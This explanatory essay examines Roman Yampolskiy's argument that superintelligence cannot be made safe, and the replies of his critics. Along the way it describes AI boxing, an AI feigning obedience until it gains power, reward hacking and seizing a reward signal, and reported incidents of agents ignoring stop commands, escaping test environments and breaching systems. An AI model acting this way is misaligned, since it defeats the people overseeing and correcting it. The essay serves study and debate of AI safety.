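# Roman Yampolskiy's argument that AI safety is a security problem that cannot be solved

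## How Yampolskiy came to treat AI safety as a security problem

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody will be able to make a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than humans in nearly every domain, reliably safe. His argument comes from computer security. He sees keeping such a system from doing serious harm as a security task, and he argues that every security system eventually fails. With a superintelligence, he says, one failure may leave nobody able to try again. To support this argument, he claims that no one can check the safety of an advanced AI with complete certainty, and that humans cannot both control a superintelligence and be safe from it. He has made versions of this case since the early 2010s, and at book length in 2024. Much of the disagreement about it concerns what kind of safety is at stake. It is much easier to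 show that engineers cannot eliminate every chance of failure than to show that they cannot make the chance small enough to accept.

Yampolskiy received his doctorate from the University at Buffalo in 2008 with a thesis on intrusion detection, the detection of unauthorized access to computer systems. He worked with behavioral biometrics, which identify people by habits such as how they type. Also in 2008, he founded the Cybersecurity Lab at Louisville. His early work on AI seems to reflect this training. His 2012 paper "Leakproofing the Singularity" dealt with confinement, or "AI boxing", which means running a possibly dangerous AI on isolated hardware with as few channels to the outside as possible, much as a security researcher runs a virus on a machine with no network connection. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) cites that paper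 for the conclusion that confining a superintelligence would be difficult. In 2016 he returned to the problem with Babcock and Kramar, this time for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to work across domains as a human can.

Yampolskiy brings these ideas together in a short paper, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity: a Timeline of AI Failures* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016). The listed co-author, M. S. Spellchecker of the Microsoft Corporation, appears to be a joke about the spelling checker in Microsoft Word, and the acknowledgements refer to "the author" in the singular.

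Part of the paper summarizes Yampolskiy's earlier studies of how an AI might become dangerous. He had sorted the causes into deliberate acts, engineering mistakes and the influence of the system's surroundings. He judged deliberate malice the worst, since a system built to do harm is just as likely to have all the other faults as well. He and Federico Pistono then described how someone might build such a system. They followed the practice of security researchers, who publish ways of breaking into software so that others can fix the flaws. Yampolskiy concluded from this work that an AI safety mechanism does not count as working unless it can withstand malevolent humans. Such a mechanism is anything that people put in place to keep an AI from causing serious harm, whether it restricts the system from outside or shapes its goals.

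### Safety and security

Engineers usually distinguish safety from security. Safety concerns unintended failures, such as a part wearing out, a sensor misreading, or an operator pressing the wrong button. Security concerns an adversary, who looks for the weakest point and tries another if the first attempt fails. Engineers can measure how fast parts wear out and design around it, but a lock's record is a poor guide to future break-ins because a burglar who can't get past the lock can try the window. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, still has separate entries for the two, defining security as protection against cyber threats and misuse, and safety as specifying normal behavior and analyzing what happens outside its bounds.

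Scott and Yampolskiy present AI safety as "an extreme subset of cybersecurity", though the 2016 paper more cautiously calls it "at least partially, an adversarial field". The adversary could be hostile people, whose existence nobody disputes, or the AI itself. Treating the AI as an adversary rests on an assumption about what it will want. A system that searches for a way around its restrictions poses a security problem in the full sense, whereas one that merely malfunctions poses a safety problem, perhaps a terrible one, with no attacker involved. In a footnote to the 2016 paper, Yampolskiy calls an adversarial situation with a superintelligence the last thing anyone wants, but adds that "we may not have a choice in the matter". Oddly, the scale that Scott and Yampolskiy later devised for the agency behind a failure (accidental, negligent, intentional, malicious) covers only human intentions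 and has no category for a machine that works against its owners.

### The timeline of failures

The timeline in Yampolskiy and Spellchecker has sixteen entries from 1959 to 2016, ten of them from 2015 and 2016. Yampolskiy includes only failures of the intelligence that the designers intended the system to have, which rules out ordinary mechanical accidents. He lists just the first occurrence of each kind of failure and leaves out hacking and other intentional causes.

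The first entry is the General Problem Solver, an early program that failed to solve real-world problems. The 1982 entry is Eurisko, a program for making discoveries that "discovered how to cheat instead". In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported a nuclear attack. The next entry is the 2010 stock market "flash crash", which trading software set off. The 2016 entries include a fatal accident with a self-driving car and a Microsoft chatbot that became abusive on Twitter.

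He divides such failures into those that arise while a system is learning and those that arise in the performance phase, when it has finished learning and is in use. In the learning phase, a system can learn something other than what its designers wanted if the two occurred together in training. His usual example is a vision system that was supposed to recognize tanks in photographs but learned to tell the backgrounds apart. He also includes badly designed rewards in this group, such as those that led a simulated cyclist to ride in circles around its target, a program to pause a game so that it would never lose, and a soccer-playing agent to keep touching the ball because it got credit for possession. Yampolskiy says much less about failures in the performance phase, and he does not sort the sixteen entries into the two groups.

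Several entries do not fit his own rules well. The paper excludes accidents with industrial robots, on the ground that they do not come from the machine's intelligence, but lists a factory robot that grabbed and killed a man in 2015. Nor was this the first such death, since Scott and Yampolskiy trace fatal robot accidents back to at least 1984. They also class the flash crash as partly malicious, calling the trades that overwhelmed the software "computer-mediated malice", which should have kept it off a list that excludes intentional causes. Another entry is a Go program's loss of one game in 2016, although the program won the match and the same paper includes that win among the great advances in AI a few pages earlier. A lost game is a failure in some sense but hardly an accident, and the same is true of the General Problem Solver, which was not very capable.

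Yampolskiy's list of AI failures does not support the "exponential trend" he sees in its dates. It doesn't account for the number of AI systems in use. If ten times as many systems produce ten times as many failures, each system is as reliable as before. The list also counts only first occurrences, so it measures how many new kinds of failure people noticed, not how often failures happened. Most of the footnotes lead to news stories and Wikipedia, and he thanks his Facebook and Twitter contacts for supplying cases. People asked in 2016 for examples of AI failure will mostly remember recent ones. That probably explains the gap between 1983 and 2010 better than a lack of failures does, since Yampolskiy himself mentions spam filters that block important emails and machine translation that garbles meaning.

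He generalizes from the list: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." He admits that this may seem trivial but thinks it is useful for predicting failures. He predicts that joke-writing software will sometimes not be funny, AI doctors will make misdiagnoses that a human doctor would not, and a Mars rover will misjudge the ground and fall into a crater.

The generalization is very likely true, largely because of the word "eventually". Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, independently of other uses. The chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which approaches certainty as *n* grows, for any *p* above zero. With one failure per thousand uses on average, the chance is about 63% after a thousand uses and over 99% after five thousand. But the same is true of kettles and elevators, and it holds whether *p* is one in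 ten or one in a billion. Some airliners still crash, so the generalization applies to them too, yet deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to figures that McGregor (2021) cites in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*.

Failing to do X also does not always cause harm. A sarcasm detector that misses a joke, for example, hurts nobody. To show that AI is dangerous, Yampolskiy needs X to be something like "stay harmless" and the failure to be large. He argues for this by treating AGI as a superset of all narrow AIs, which are systems built for one domain that cannot switch to another without redesign. An AGI would then have every failure of every narrow system, combinations of those failures, and new "superfailures" that could threaten humanity. He is extrapolating from narrow systems to AGI, and nothing in the sixteen entries tests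 that step.

The exclusion of hacking is the timeline's most awkward feature for the security argument, because it makes the timeline a record of accidents. Such a record shows that AI systems go wrong on their own, which concerns safety in the engineer's sense, but it provides almost no evidence about whether defences hold against an intelligent adversary. For that, Yampolskiy turns to locks, prisons and ciphers, and generalizes from them to what he calls the Fundamental Theorem of Security.

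### What became of the forecast

The 2016 paper also predicts that AI failures and deliberate, malevolent incidents will both grow "in frequency and severity proportionate to AIs' capability". Yampolskiy repeated the prediction of more frequent and more serious failures in the journal version, Yampolskiy (2018), *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, which does not list Spellchecker as a co-author. Its abstract describes it as a first attempt at a public data set of AI failures, and by then the list had grown to several dozen.

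The AI Incident Database, a larger data set that drew partly on Yampolskiy's, opened in 2020. It collects cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused real-world harm. McGregor, who introduced it, thanks Yampolskiy first among the people who submitted incidents and credits him with Incident 1, about unsuitable videos in the YouTube Kids app. The timeline lists the same case under 2015.

The forecast has done well on raw counts. Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database stayed under 100 incidents a year until 2022, then reached 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. A separate OECD monitor, which automatically gathers news reports in many languages, counted 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest month. The AI Incident Database's numbering had reached 1697 by September 2026, but that figure is a poor measure of pace because editors also add old cases. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident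 Roundup*, lists 148 additions from May to July 2026 and warns against treating the clusters among them as frequencies. One cluster comes from Kosovo because Atherton, an editor at the database, had decided to go through older local news coverage there.

Incident counts still usually lack a matching measure of how much AI is used. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), including McGregor, explain in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a rising count can reflect more harm per use, more use, or more reporting, for example during a burst of press interest. Self-driving cars are a rare case where usage is measured, since California requires companies to report both collisions and miles driven. Elsewhere there are only rough substitutes, and the ones available suggest that harm per use is not rising. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents,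 an index of usage grows substantially faster than an index of incidents. The OECD (2025) notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

Reporting also skews which harms are counted. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a funnel in which only some incidents reach a database. If a chatbot in the United States produces something shocking that goes viral, the incident will almost certainly be recorded. A credit-scoring model that penalizes certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language probably won't be, because the harm is spread across many people and no journalist covers it. The true number of incidents is therefore surely higher than the databases show, but nobody knows whether unrecorded incidents have grown faster or slower than recorded ones.

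Much of the visible growth is in a kind of incident that the original timeline left out. According to TechRound, the news site Cybernews counted 346 incidents from 2025, of which 179 involved deepfakes (fake audio, video or images). Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that cases of malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. Yampolskiy predicted more malevolent incidents, so the growth in malicious use counts in his favor. But it does not support the rule about X, because a voice-cloning program that helps a swindler has done what its makers built it to do.

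It is harder to judge whether incidents have become more severe. On the 2016 list, the entry that could have had the worst outcome is the false nuclear alarm of 1983, and the latest year includes a lost board game, so severity does not rise steadily over time. For the newer data, Booth describes a tool that uses a language model to sort the database's incidents by type and severity, but its makers have not yet fully validated it.

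Reports about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on accounts and computers with little supervision, come nearest to what Yampolskiy was worried about. In one case on Atherton's list, an agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta alignment director's emails in February 2026 despite commands to stop. An agent that carries on after such a command has got past a limit that someone set for it, which is closer to a defeated defence than anything on the 2016 timeline. The Loss of Control Observatory recorded more than 300 reports of AI systems escaping users' control, lying or ignoring instructions in July 2026, almost double the number for June (The News International, *AI loss of control incidents hit record high*, 2026). The rise probably owes more to usage and attention than to a matching jump in capability. The companies' internal tallies are far larger. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident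 toll has risen to tens of thousands*, cites an Axios report of tens of thousands of agent incidents at OpenAI and other firms, most with no known harm outside the companies. Atherton's three-month batch has eleven entries under agents and cybersecurity. The definitions differ, but the gap suggests that few incidents reach a public database. The missing cases are not all minor. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two of its newly disclosed incidents "critical" and had taken months to discover them.

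## The argument that every security system eventually fails

After his list of failures, Yampolskiy turns to a general argument about security. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker do not number its steps, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Every security system eventually fails.
2. An AI safety mechanism is a security system.
3. Cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, whereas AI safety has to keep that number at zero.
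4. The first failure of a superintelligence may be final, so nobody gets to learn from it.

Yampolskiy concludes in a footnote, "It seems that long term AI Safety can't succeed." In the abstract of the 2018 journal version, he still demands zero successful attacks and calls that level of performance unachievable.

If every safety mechanism is certain to fail at some point, and one failure is enough to lose everything, then no mechanism is adequate. The reasoning holds together well enough, but the premises are open to doubt, especially their use of the words "eventually" and "may".

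### The Fundamental Theorem of Security

Yampolskiy's Fundamental Theorem of Security states that "every security system will eventually fail" and that "there is no such thing as a 100% secure system". He generalizes from a long list of broken defences rather than proving it. People have picked locks, escaped from supermax prisons, bribed police officers, cloned credit cards and fooled biometric scanners. He writes that in thousands of years, every safety or security measure has eventually failed. Scott and Yampolskiy treat the theorem as a restatement of his rule that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X, although an AI can fail at its task without a security breach, as when a joke-writing program writes an unfunny joke.

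The claim that every security system eventually fails holds for kinds of defence, but not for many individual defences. People have picked locks, but many locks were scrapped without ever being picked, and most guarded leaders are not assassinated. One cipher, the one-time pad, has even been proven perfectly secret if its key is random, as long as the message, and never reused. Yampolskiy could fairly answer that a cipher is only part of a security system. In the 1940s, for example, Soviet codemakers issued some key pages twice, which let American analysts read some of the messages.

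"If your security system has not failed, just wait longer," he adds. No observation could refute this, since a system that has held for a thousand years might still fail later. But a long record without failures is evidence that failures are rare. Suppose someone thinks a vault's risk of a break-in is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% a year. After a century without a break-in, that person should consider the lower figure about 73% likely.

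The claim that every security system eventually fails does not specify how likely failure is in any given year. Let *p*ₜ be the chance that a system fails in year *t*, given that it has lasted until then. The chance that it lasts *n* years is (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). With a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of lasting a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the chance of survival tends to zero over time. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the system has about a 98% chance of never failing, because the yearly risks add up to only 2%. In general, as long as no single year's risk is 100%, the chance of never failing is above zero exactly when the yearly risks have a finite sum.

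| Yearly risk of failure | Chance of lasting a century | Chance of lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every year | 0.003% | 0 |
| 1% every year | 37% | 0 |
| 0.01% every year | 99% | 0 |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 95% | 0, but still 87% after a million years |
| 1% at first, falling by 9% a year | 89% | 89% |
| 1% at first, halving every year | 98% | 98% |

The theorem's two halves are different claims. A system whose risk halves every year is never 100% secure, but it will probably never fail. A system with a constant annual risk of 0.01% is certain to fail eventually, but most people would accept that risk for the next hundred years.

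Halving a risk every year is hard. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, notes in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that commercial aviation took 50 years to cut its fatality rate about a hundredfold, or roughly 9% a year. By the arithmetic above, even at this slower pace, a risk that starts at 1% would have an 89% chance of never coming true. But airlines improved safety by investigating crashes, and Barak doubts that AI developers have 50 years. AI developers also have no single outcome to track, such as whether a plane landed safely.

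Yampolskiy expects the risk to rise. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, the host asked whether defenders could anticipate an AI's methods as they do in cybersecurity. Yampolskiy replied that they could keep up "for a while" but not indefinitely, because at some point "the cognitive gap is too big". If he is right, the chance of survival shrinks faster than it would under any constant risk. But this is a forecast about AI, and the history of locks and prisons can't settle it. He also compares safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, calling it a "perpetual safety machine". Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would break the laws of thermodynamics, but nobody has found a comparable law about safety.

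### The Safe Human Problem

In the 2016 paper, Yampolskiy argues that an AI safety mechanism is a security system by comparing AIs with people. He borrows the idea of reduction from theoretical computer science: problem A reduces to problem B if a solution to B would also provide a solution to A. He says that making an AGI safe reduces to making one particular human safe, which he calls the Safe Human Problem. In both cases, the aim is to control an agent that has at least human intelligence and can affect its surroundings. Rewriting a person's DNA is harder than rewriting source code, but he considers it just as possible in theory. He only sketches the formal version, which would use a Turing test (a test of whether a judge can tell a machine from a human) restricted to questions of safety.

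He adds that people have tried for millennia to make humans safe through education, law, religion, punishment, love and even eugenics. Yet humans still lie, steal and kill, "usually in proportion to how much they can get away with", and powerful dictators do so on a large scale. This is why he calls AI safety a partly adversarial field.

The reduction cannot show that AI safety is impossible, because it runs in the wrong direction. If A reduces to B, then solving B solves A, and if A is impossible then so is B. But B can be impossible while A is easy. For example, Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop running. The easy question of whether 7 is even reduces to this impossible problem, because we can write a program that stops only if 7 is even and ask whether it stops.

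To show that safe AGI is impossible, Yampolskiy would need the opposite reduction, in which anyone able to build a safe AGI could also make any given human safe. That seems doubtful, because the builders of an AGI can choose among designs and need only one that works, whereas the Safe Human Problem starts with a human who already exists.

He later offered another reduction with the same fault. According to von Wendt and Ellen's summary of his paper on whether humans can control AI, he reduces AI safety to perfect security for all computers and networks, then points out that "perfect security is impossible and even good security is rare". Here it isn't even clear that perfect security would make AI safe, since an AI on a perfectly secure network could still talk a person into helping it. Yampolskiy himself quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier's remark that only amateurs attack machines,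 while professionals target people.

The comparison with humans works better as a plain analogy. Many researchers hope to make AI safe by teaching it human values, and Yampolskiy replies that humans already have human values and are still dangerous. That is a good reason not to rely on values alone. But he also says that the best anyone can do with humans is reduce their unsafe tendencies to a level society can survive. Societies have managed that so far, even though no human is perfectly safe.

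### The dispute over the security analogy

The main objection to treating AI safety as security is that an AI with good goals is not an attacker. If developers manage to give a superintelligence goals that suit humans, it has no reason to look for a way around its restrictions.

Yampolskiy has two replies. The first is that malicious humans remain, and they may steal, alter or mislead even a well-meaning AI. This is true, and it makes AI safety partly a security problem. But these attackers are human, and a friendly superintelligence could help keep them out.

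His other reply is that a superintelligence may discard its goals. He argues that intelligent people work hard to remove their own biases, so a superintelligent machine might see its "soft spot for humans" as another bias and remove it. He gives the example of people who are taught as children that their purpose is to serve God and later abandon that belief. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he repeated the example and said he worries less about AIs that lie today than about AIs that "later change their mind" once they are capable and in use. He added that changing course can be rational, because honesty and obedience may be the best policy for an employee but not for the same person after a promotion to boss.

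The religious example is weaker than it looks. Many people stop serving God because they no longer believe that God exists, but an AI that cares about humans is unlikely to stop believing that humans exist. It would also judge any plan to stop caring by its current goals, and the plan would look bad by that standard. The employee example is more worrying because the employee's goals never change. Someone who obeyed only because they lacked power stops obeying once they gain it, and developers who had seen only obedience from an AI like this would have had no warning.

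Other critics argue that the analogy fits machine learning poorly. A neural network will often still work after engineers double its size or swap two neighbouring layers, whereas swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol will usually ruin it. Training also has no opponent. Attackers can study a filter that stops 99% of new attacks and soon get past it nearly every time, but when a training method produces good values 99% of the time, the training algorithm isn't searching for ways to lower that figure. An AI also doesn't have to withstand every conceivable input to count as safe. Most decent people would do something terrible under enough pain or exhaustion, but they try to avoid such situations, and an AI with good values might do the same. These critics want developers to avoid creating a hostile intelligence, since probably no defence could hold against every possible one.

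Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defends the analogy but agrees that the attacker is not essential to it. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue, a security expert describes a program that takes one kilobyte of input and misbehaves on 10^100 of the about 10^2400 possible inputs. Trying a billion random inputs a second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program might find one quickly. The danger comes from anything that searches for unusual results, whether or not it means harm.

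Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, also by Yudkowsky, has an example with no attacker. AIXI is a theoretical agent that does whatever brings it the most reward, and its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that programmers would steer it by controlling the reward signal. Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of the signal. Doing so would be the best way to do what it was designed to do, not a malfunction or a rebellion. Yudkowsky also explains why this kind of problem is harder than ordinary engineering, such as bridge building, where it is enough to find one design that stands up. A security engineer has to find a design for which every attack within the opponents' reach fails, and can't be sure of having done so just because all the attacks so far have failed.

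Yampolskiy concludes that the defender must lose, but Yudkowsky does not. The expert in the dialogue explains how to protect passwords. An ordinary programmer hides the password file, then encrypts it, then hides the key. A better programmer stores only a one-way hash, a scrambled version that the computer can check a password against but cannot turn back into the password, so a thief who reads the file still can't log in with what it contains. Similarly, the expert says, developers should build an AI that never searches for ways to hurt people, instead of one that searches and finds every route blocked. If a system really has no way to misbehave, the opponent's cleverness doesn't matter. The expert still wants further lines of defence, in case the reasoning behind the first is wrong.

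Both sides accept that an AI with bad goals would be an adversary. They disagree about how likely training is to produce such an AI, and the record of computer security provides little evidence on that question.

The dispute over analogies resumed in late 2025, when Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) objected in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had written a book predicting human extinction that relied on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. A commenter, S.K., replied in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* that Yudkowsky's fondness for metaphor is an unfortunate quirk that makes the arguments look worse without making them less relevant to reality. That is a fair defence if an argument also works without its metaphors, but Yampolskiy's depends more heavily on analogy because his evidence that defences fail comes mostly from locks,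 prisons and passwords.

### Zero failures and one chance

Yampolskiy says that a typical security failure is partial, such as a small data leak, whereas with a superintelligence "failure or success is a binary option". Even if the outcome is binary, the probability of failure can be large or small. A parachute either opens or doesn't, but skydivers still care whether it fails once in a hundred jumps or once in a million. Yampolskiy accepts elsewhere that the risk can vary. The 2016 paper says that "at best we will end up with a probabilistically safe system", and according to the summary by von Wendt and Ellen, "we can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts". If effort lowers the risk, demanding zero failures does not help determine by how much.

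An attack that gets past one mechanism also need not end in disaster. Barak expects AI safety to depend on defence in depth, the use of several imperfect barriers so that one can stop attacks that another misses. If three barriers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets through all three. The assumption that they fail independently is the weak point of this calculation. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the security expert points out that if someone hides seven keys in seven places on a disk, an attacker who finds a way to read the disk directly may get all seven at once. A superintelligence might likewise find one method that defeats every barrier.

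On the podcast, Yampolskiy said that defenders have an infinite surface to protect while "attackers only need to find one exploit". Barak argues that defenders can have the advantage if they concentrate on detection. An attacker has to get past a chatbot's refusals only once to get a dangerous answer, but has to avoid notice with every query to stay hidden. If each step of a long plan carries a 5% chance of detection, independently of the others, a plan with a hundred steps has only a 0.6% chance of going unnoticed. Detection helps only if it comes before the damage and people can still act on it, and Yampolskiy doubts both in the case of a superintelligence. He writes that it might act too quickly or too far away for anyone to notice.

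The most serious part of Yampolskiy's argument is his claim that there will be only one chance to make superintelligence safe. Without it, the rest would describe an ordinary security problem. He told Fridman that the victim of a hack gets a new password and a new credit card and moves on, but that developers of superintelligence would have to write the most complex software ever with no bugs on the first try, and it would have to stay that way for a century or more.

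A recent case from cryptography shows how defenders can get a second chance. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there, so people had been relying on a faulty defence without knowing it, much as Yampolskiy would predict. But the companies say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. They told the US government, kept their methods secret, and plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

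The replacement was available because cryptographers had spent years preparing for quantum computers. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, unless it breaks all the hard problems that codes depend on. Some replacements go less well. Barak mentions that many systems still used the MD5 algorithm in 2020, although its weaknesses were known in 1996.

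In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI say that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can test a superintelligence this way, since a human can't stand in for something much more intelligent and "only one test run would ever be possible". Engineers sometimes have to succeed on the first try. Arbital gives the example of NASA, whose software practices aim for a decent chance of success on missions it cannot repeat. But a decent chance of success would be a poor standard for something that could kill everyone.

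Whether there is only one chance depends on how much people can learn from the failures of weaker systems. People survived the failures disclosed in 2026, in which AI agents had left test environments and broken into other systems, including the July breach of Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Fridman argued in 2024 that capabilities grow in steps, so people should be able to see dangers coming and prepare for them. Yampolskiy answered that the damage is proportionate to what a system can do, so he would expect small failures from today's limited systems. He also said that a more capable AI might behave well for years while it gathered resources, in which case the smaller failures would stop before the final one. This is possible, but only if the AI is already hostile and never reveals it.

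Yampolskiy writes that even the first failure of a superintelligence "may" be final, but he does not say how likely that is. Suppose that safety mechanisms have a 10% chance of failing each year and that one failure in a thousand is final. The yearly risk of a final failure is 0.01%, which leaves a 99% chance of avoiding one for a century. If half of all failures are final, that chance falls to about 0.6%.

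Barak thinks the share depends on what else exists at the time. He says a single superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed, but that its power relative to others is what matters. With its present weapons, North Korea could perhaps have ruled the world of 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated. If most superintelligences work for humans, they might be able to restrain one that does not. In his Arbital article, Yudkowsky argues against plans that set AIs against each other. He thinks superintelligences could probably find ways to cooperate, and that people who propose such plans tend to imagine the AIs would simply give up trying.

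## Unverifiability: why he holds that safety cannot be proved

If developers could prove, before switching on a superintelligence, that it would never do serious harm, they would not need a second chance. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), Yampolskiy argues that no proof can be completely certain, so a proof of safety cannot be either. He calls this limit more general than Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements.

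### The regress of verifiers

Yampolskiy defines a verifier as an agent that checks a proof step by step from the axioms to make sure that the theorem follows. Human mathematicians have usually done this job, but he cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors. The mathematical community is more reliable than any one member. Mechanical proof checkers, programs that compare each step with a fixed list of rules, can handle proofs too long for anyone to read, though they are worse than people at understanding a proof as a whole. He also includes hypothetical verifiers, such as a superintelligence that checks the proofs of other superintelligences. He treats checking a program as a form of checking a proof, so his argument also covers software.

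A program that checks a proof may have a bug, and a person who checks the program may make a mistake. Every checker needs another checker, and Yampolskiy says the chain usually ends with a single human whose mind nobody can verify. A verifier that checks itself doesn't help, because a faulty one might approve itself. Further checks make it more probable that the proof is correct, but the probability never reaches 100%. He applies this to his own paper, which he says is "certainly not guaranteed to be correct, but probably is".

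The remaining doubt can become very small. Suppose a third of proofs contain an error, correct proofs always pass, and each checker independently misses an error one time in ten. A proof that has passed three checkers then has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being wrong, and one that has passed six has about a 1 in 2 million chance. Yampolskiy accepts this in his conclusion, where he expects probabilistic methods to provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for".

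He may even be conceding too much, because different checkers can miss the same errors. If every checker misses the same 1% of errors, the chance that an approved proof is wrong never falls below about 1 in 200, no matter how many checkers there are. More assurance then requires a different kind of checker.

The regress is also no more of a problem for AI than for anything else. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude spent 11 days rewriting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Hardly anyone doubted the theorem even before this, yet someone could still ask who checked Lean, or who checked that 2 + 2 = 4. If an argument casts the same doubt on arithmetic as on superintelligence, it gives no particular reason to fear superintelligence. A safe AI also doesn't become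 dangerous because nobody can prove that it is safe. Yampolskiy concludes that AI is "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe", but a system with a one in a billion chance of causing harm is potentially unsafe too.

### Systems that learn

In the same paper, Yampolskiy makes a better argument, which does not depend on the regress. Unlike other software, an AI learns new behavior and acts in situations its designers did not foresee. He quotes Gerwin Klein, who led the verification of seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). Klein says that if you want a system capable of truly unexpected behavior, "by definition you cannot verify that it is safe".

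Yampolskiy makes an exception for simple systems. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he grants that people can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code, and that it is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe". By the standard of his 2016 paper, such verification would be impossible, since whoever checks the program could be mistaken. He seems to have returned to the ordinary meaning of "verify", which is to make sure that every case is covered. A laptop can quickly check all 5,478 positions that can come up in tic-tac-toe, but nobody can list every case for a system that talks to people or writes software.

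Klein's remark still goes too far, because people can sometimes set limits on behavior that they can't predict. Nobody knows what move a strong chess program will choose next, but its programmers can prove that the move will be legal if a small filter blocks illegal ones. Yampolskiy quotes an assessment that such a filter is "marginally more feasible" than verifying the AI behind it. But chess has exact rules about which moves are legal. The same assessment points out that nobody has a complete physical model of the world for predicting what an agent's actions will lead to. A filter could easily limit an AI to sending emails, but it could not easily stop the AI from using them to talk somebody into something harmful.

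Yampolskiy also proposes that capability and control form a "conjugate pair", like position and momentum in quantum mechanics, where more precision about one means less about the other. Physicists can derive Heisenberg's principle as an inequality with a known constant, but Yampolskiy has no units for capability or control and derives no bound, so his version is a conjecture about a trend. It is plausible because a system that can do more has more ways to go wrong, and testers can try a smaller share of them. But there are exceptions, such as a chess program that plays better when it searches twice as deep, while its filter still blocks every illegal move.

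### Rice's theorem

The most rigorous result Yampolskiy cites against verification is a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than of its code. If two programs run forever on the same inputs and give the same outputs on all others, then either both have such a property or neither does. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that, for any non-trivial property of this kind, no program can always determine correctly whether a given program has it.

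The proof relies on Turing's result about the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop:

1. Suppose that a checker C can always tell whether a program has property P. Suppose also that a program that never stops on any input lacks P. (If it has P, the same argument works with "lacks P" in place of "has P".) Pick some program Q that has P.
2. Take any program M and any input x, and build a new program N. Whatever input N receives, it first runs M on x, throws away the result, and then runs Q on the input it received.
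3. If M stops on x, N behaves exactly like Q, so it has P. If M never stops on x, N never stops either, so it lacks P.
4. C's answer about N would therefore reveal whether M stops on x. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case, so C cannot exist.

Yampolskiy calls the safety of AI "the most non-trivial property possible", but Rice's theorem has no degrees of non-triviality. Answering 7 when given 3 is as non-trivial a property as safety. He also quotes a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that applies the same idea to harm. They imagine a program that runs another program and harms people if that other program ever stops. A perfect detector of harmful programs would have to determine whether any given program stops, which is impossible. Yampolskiy notes that this holds "only for arbitrary programs".

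Rice ruled out only a single method that gives the right answer for every program. His theorem still allows a checker that approves only the programs it can prove safe and rejects all the others, including some safe ones. Compilers, which translate source code into a form that a machine can run, already do something like this when they reject programs that might mix up text and numbers. In *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of such theorems, Mario Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that they "deny 100%-guarantees for security", which is a much weaker claim than that nobody can verify any AI.

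Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the standard reply, which is that developers can choose to build a machine whose safety they can check. He writes that "we would be toast" if we had to control a highly intelligent machine that was simply handed to us, as if it had come from outer space.

### The 9% estimate

Yampolskiy agrees with this reply in theory but doubts that developers will act on it. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, may draw more than 10,000 people to its main event and up to 100 to a safety workshop. From this he estimates that about 1% of AI researchers work on safety. Even if each of them is ten times as productive as other researchers, he gives at most a 9% chance (10/(10 + 99)) that the first AGI will be built with safety in mind. In the other 91% of cases, he says, people will have to deal with an arbitrary AI, and Rice's theorem will apply.

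This calculation assumes that the first AGI will come from a researcher picked at random, with more productive researchers more likely to be picked. In 2026, however, a few large companies build the most capable models, and their safety staff work on those models whatever their share of conference attendees. The result also depends heavily on the guessed inputs. If 5% of researchers worked on safety, the same formula would give 34%.

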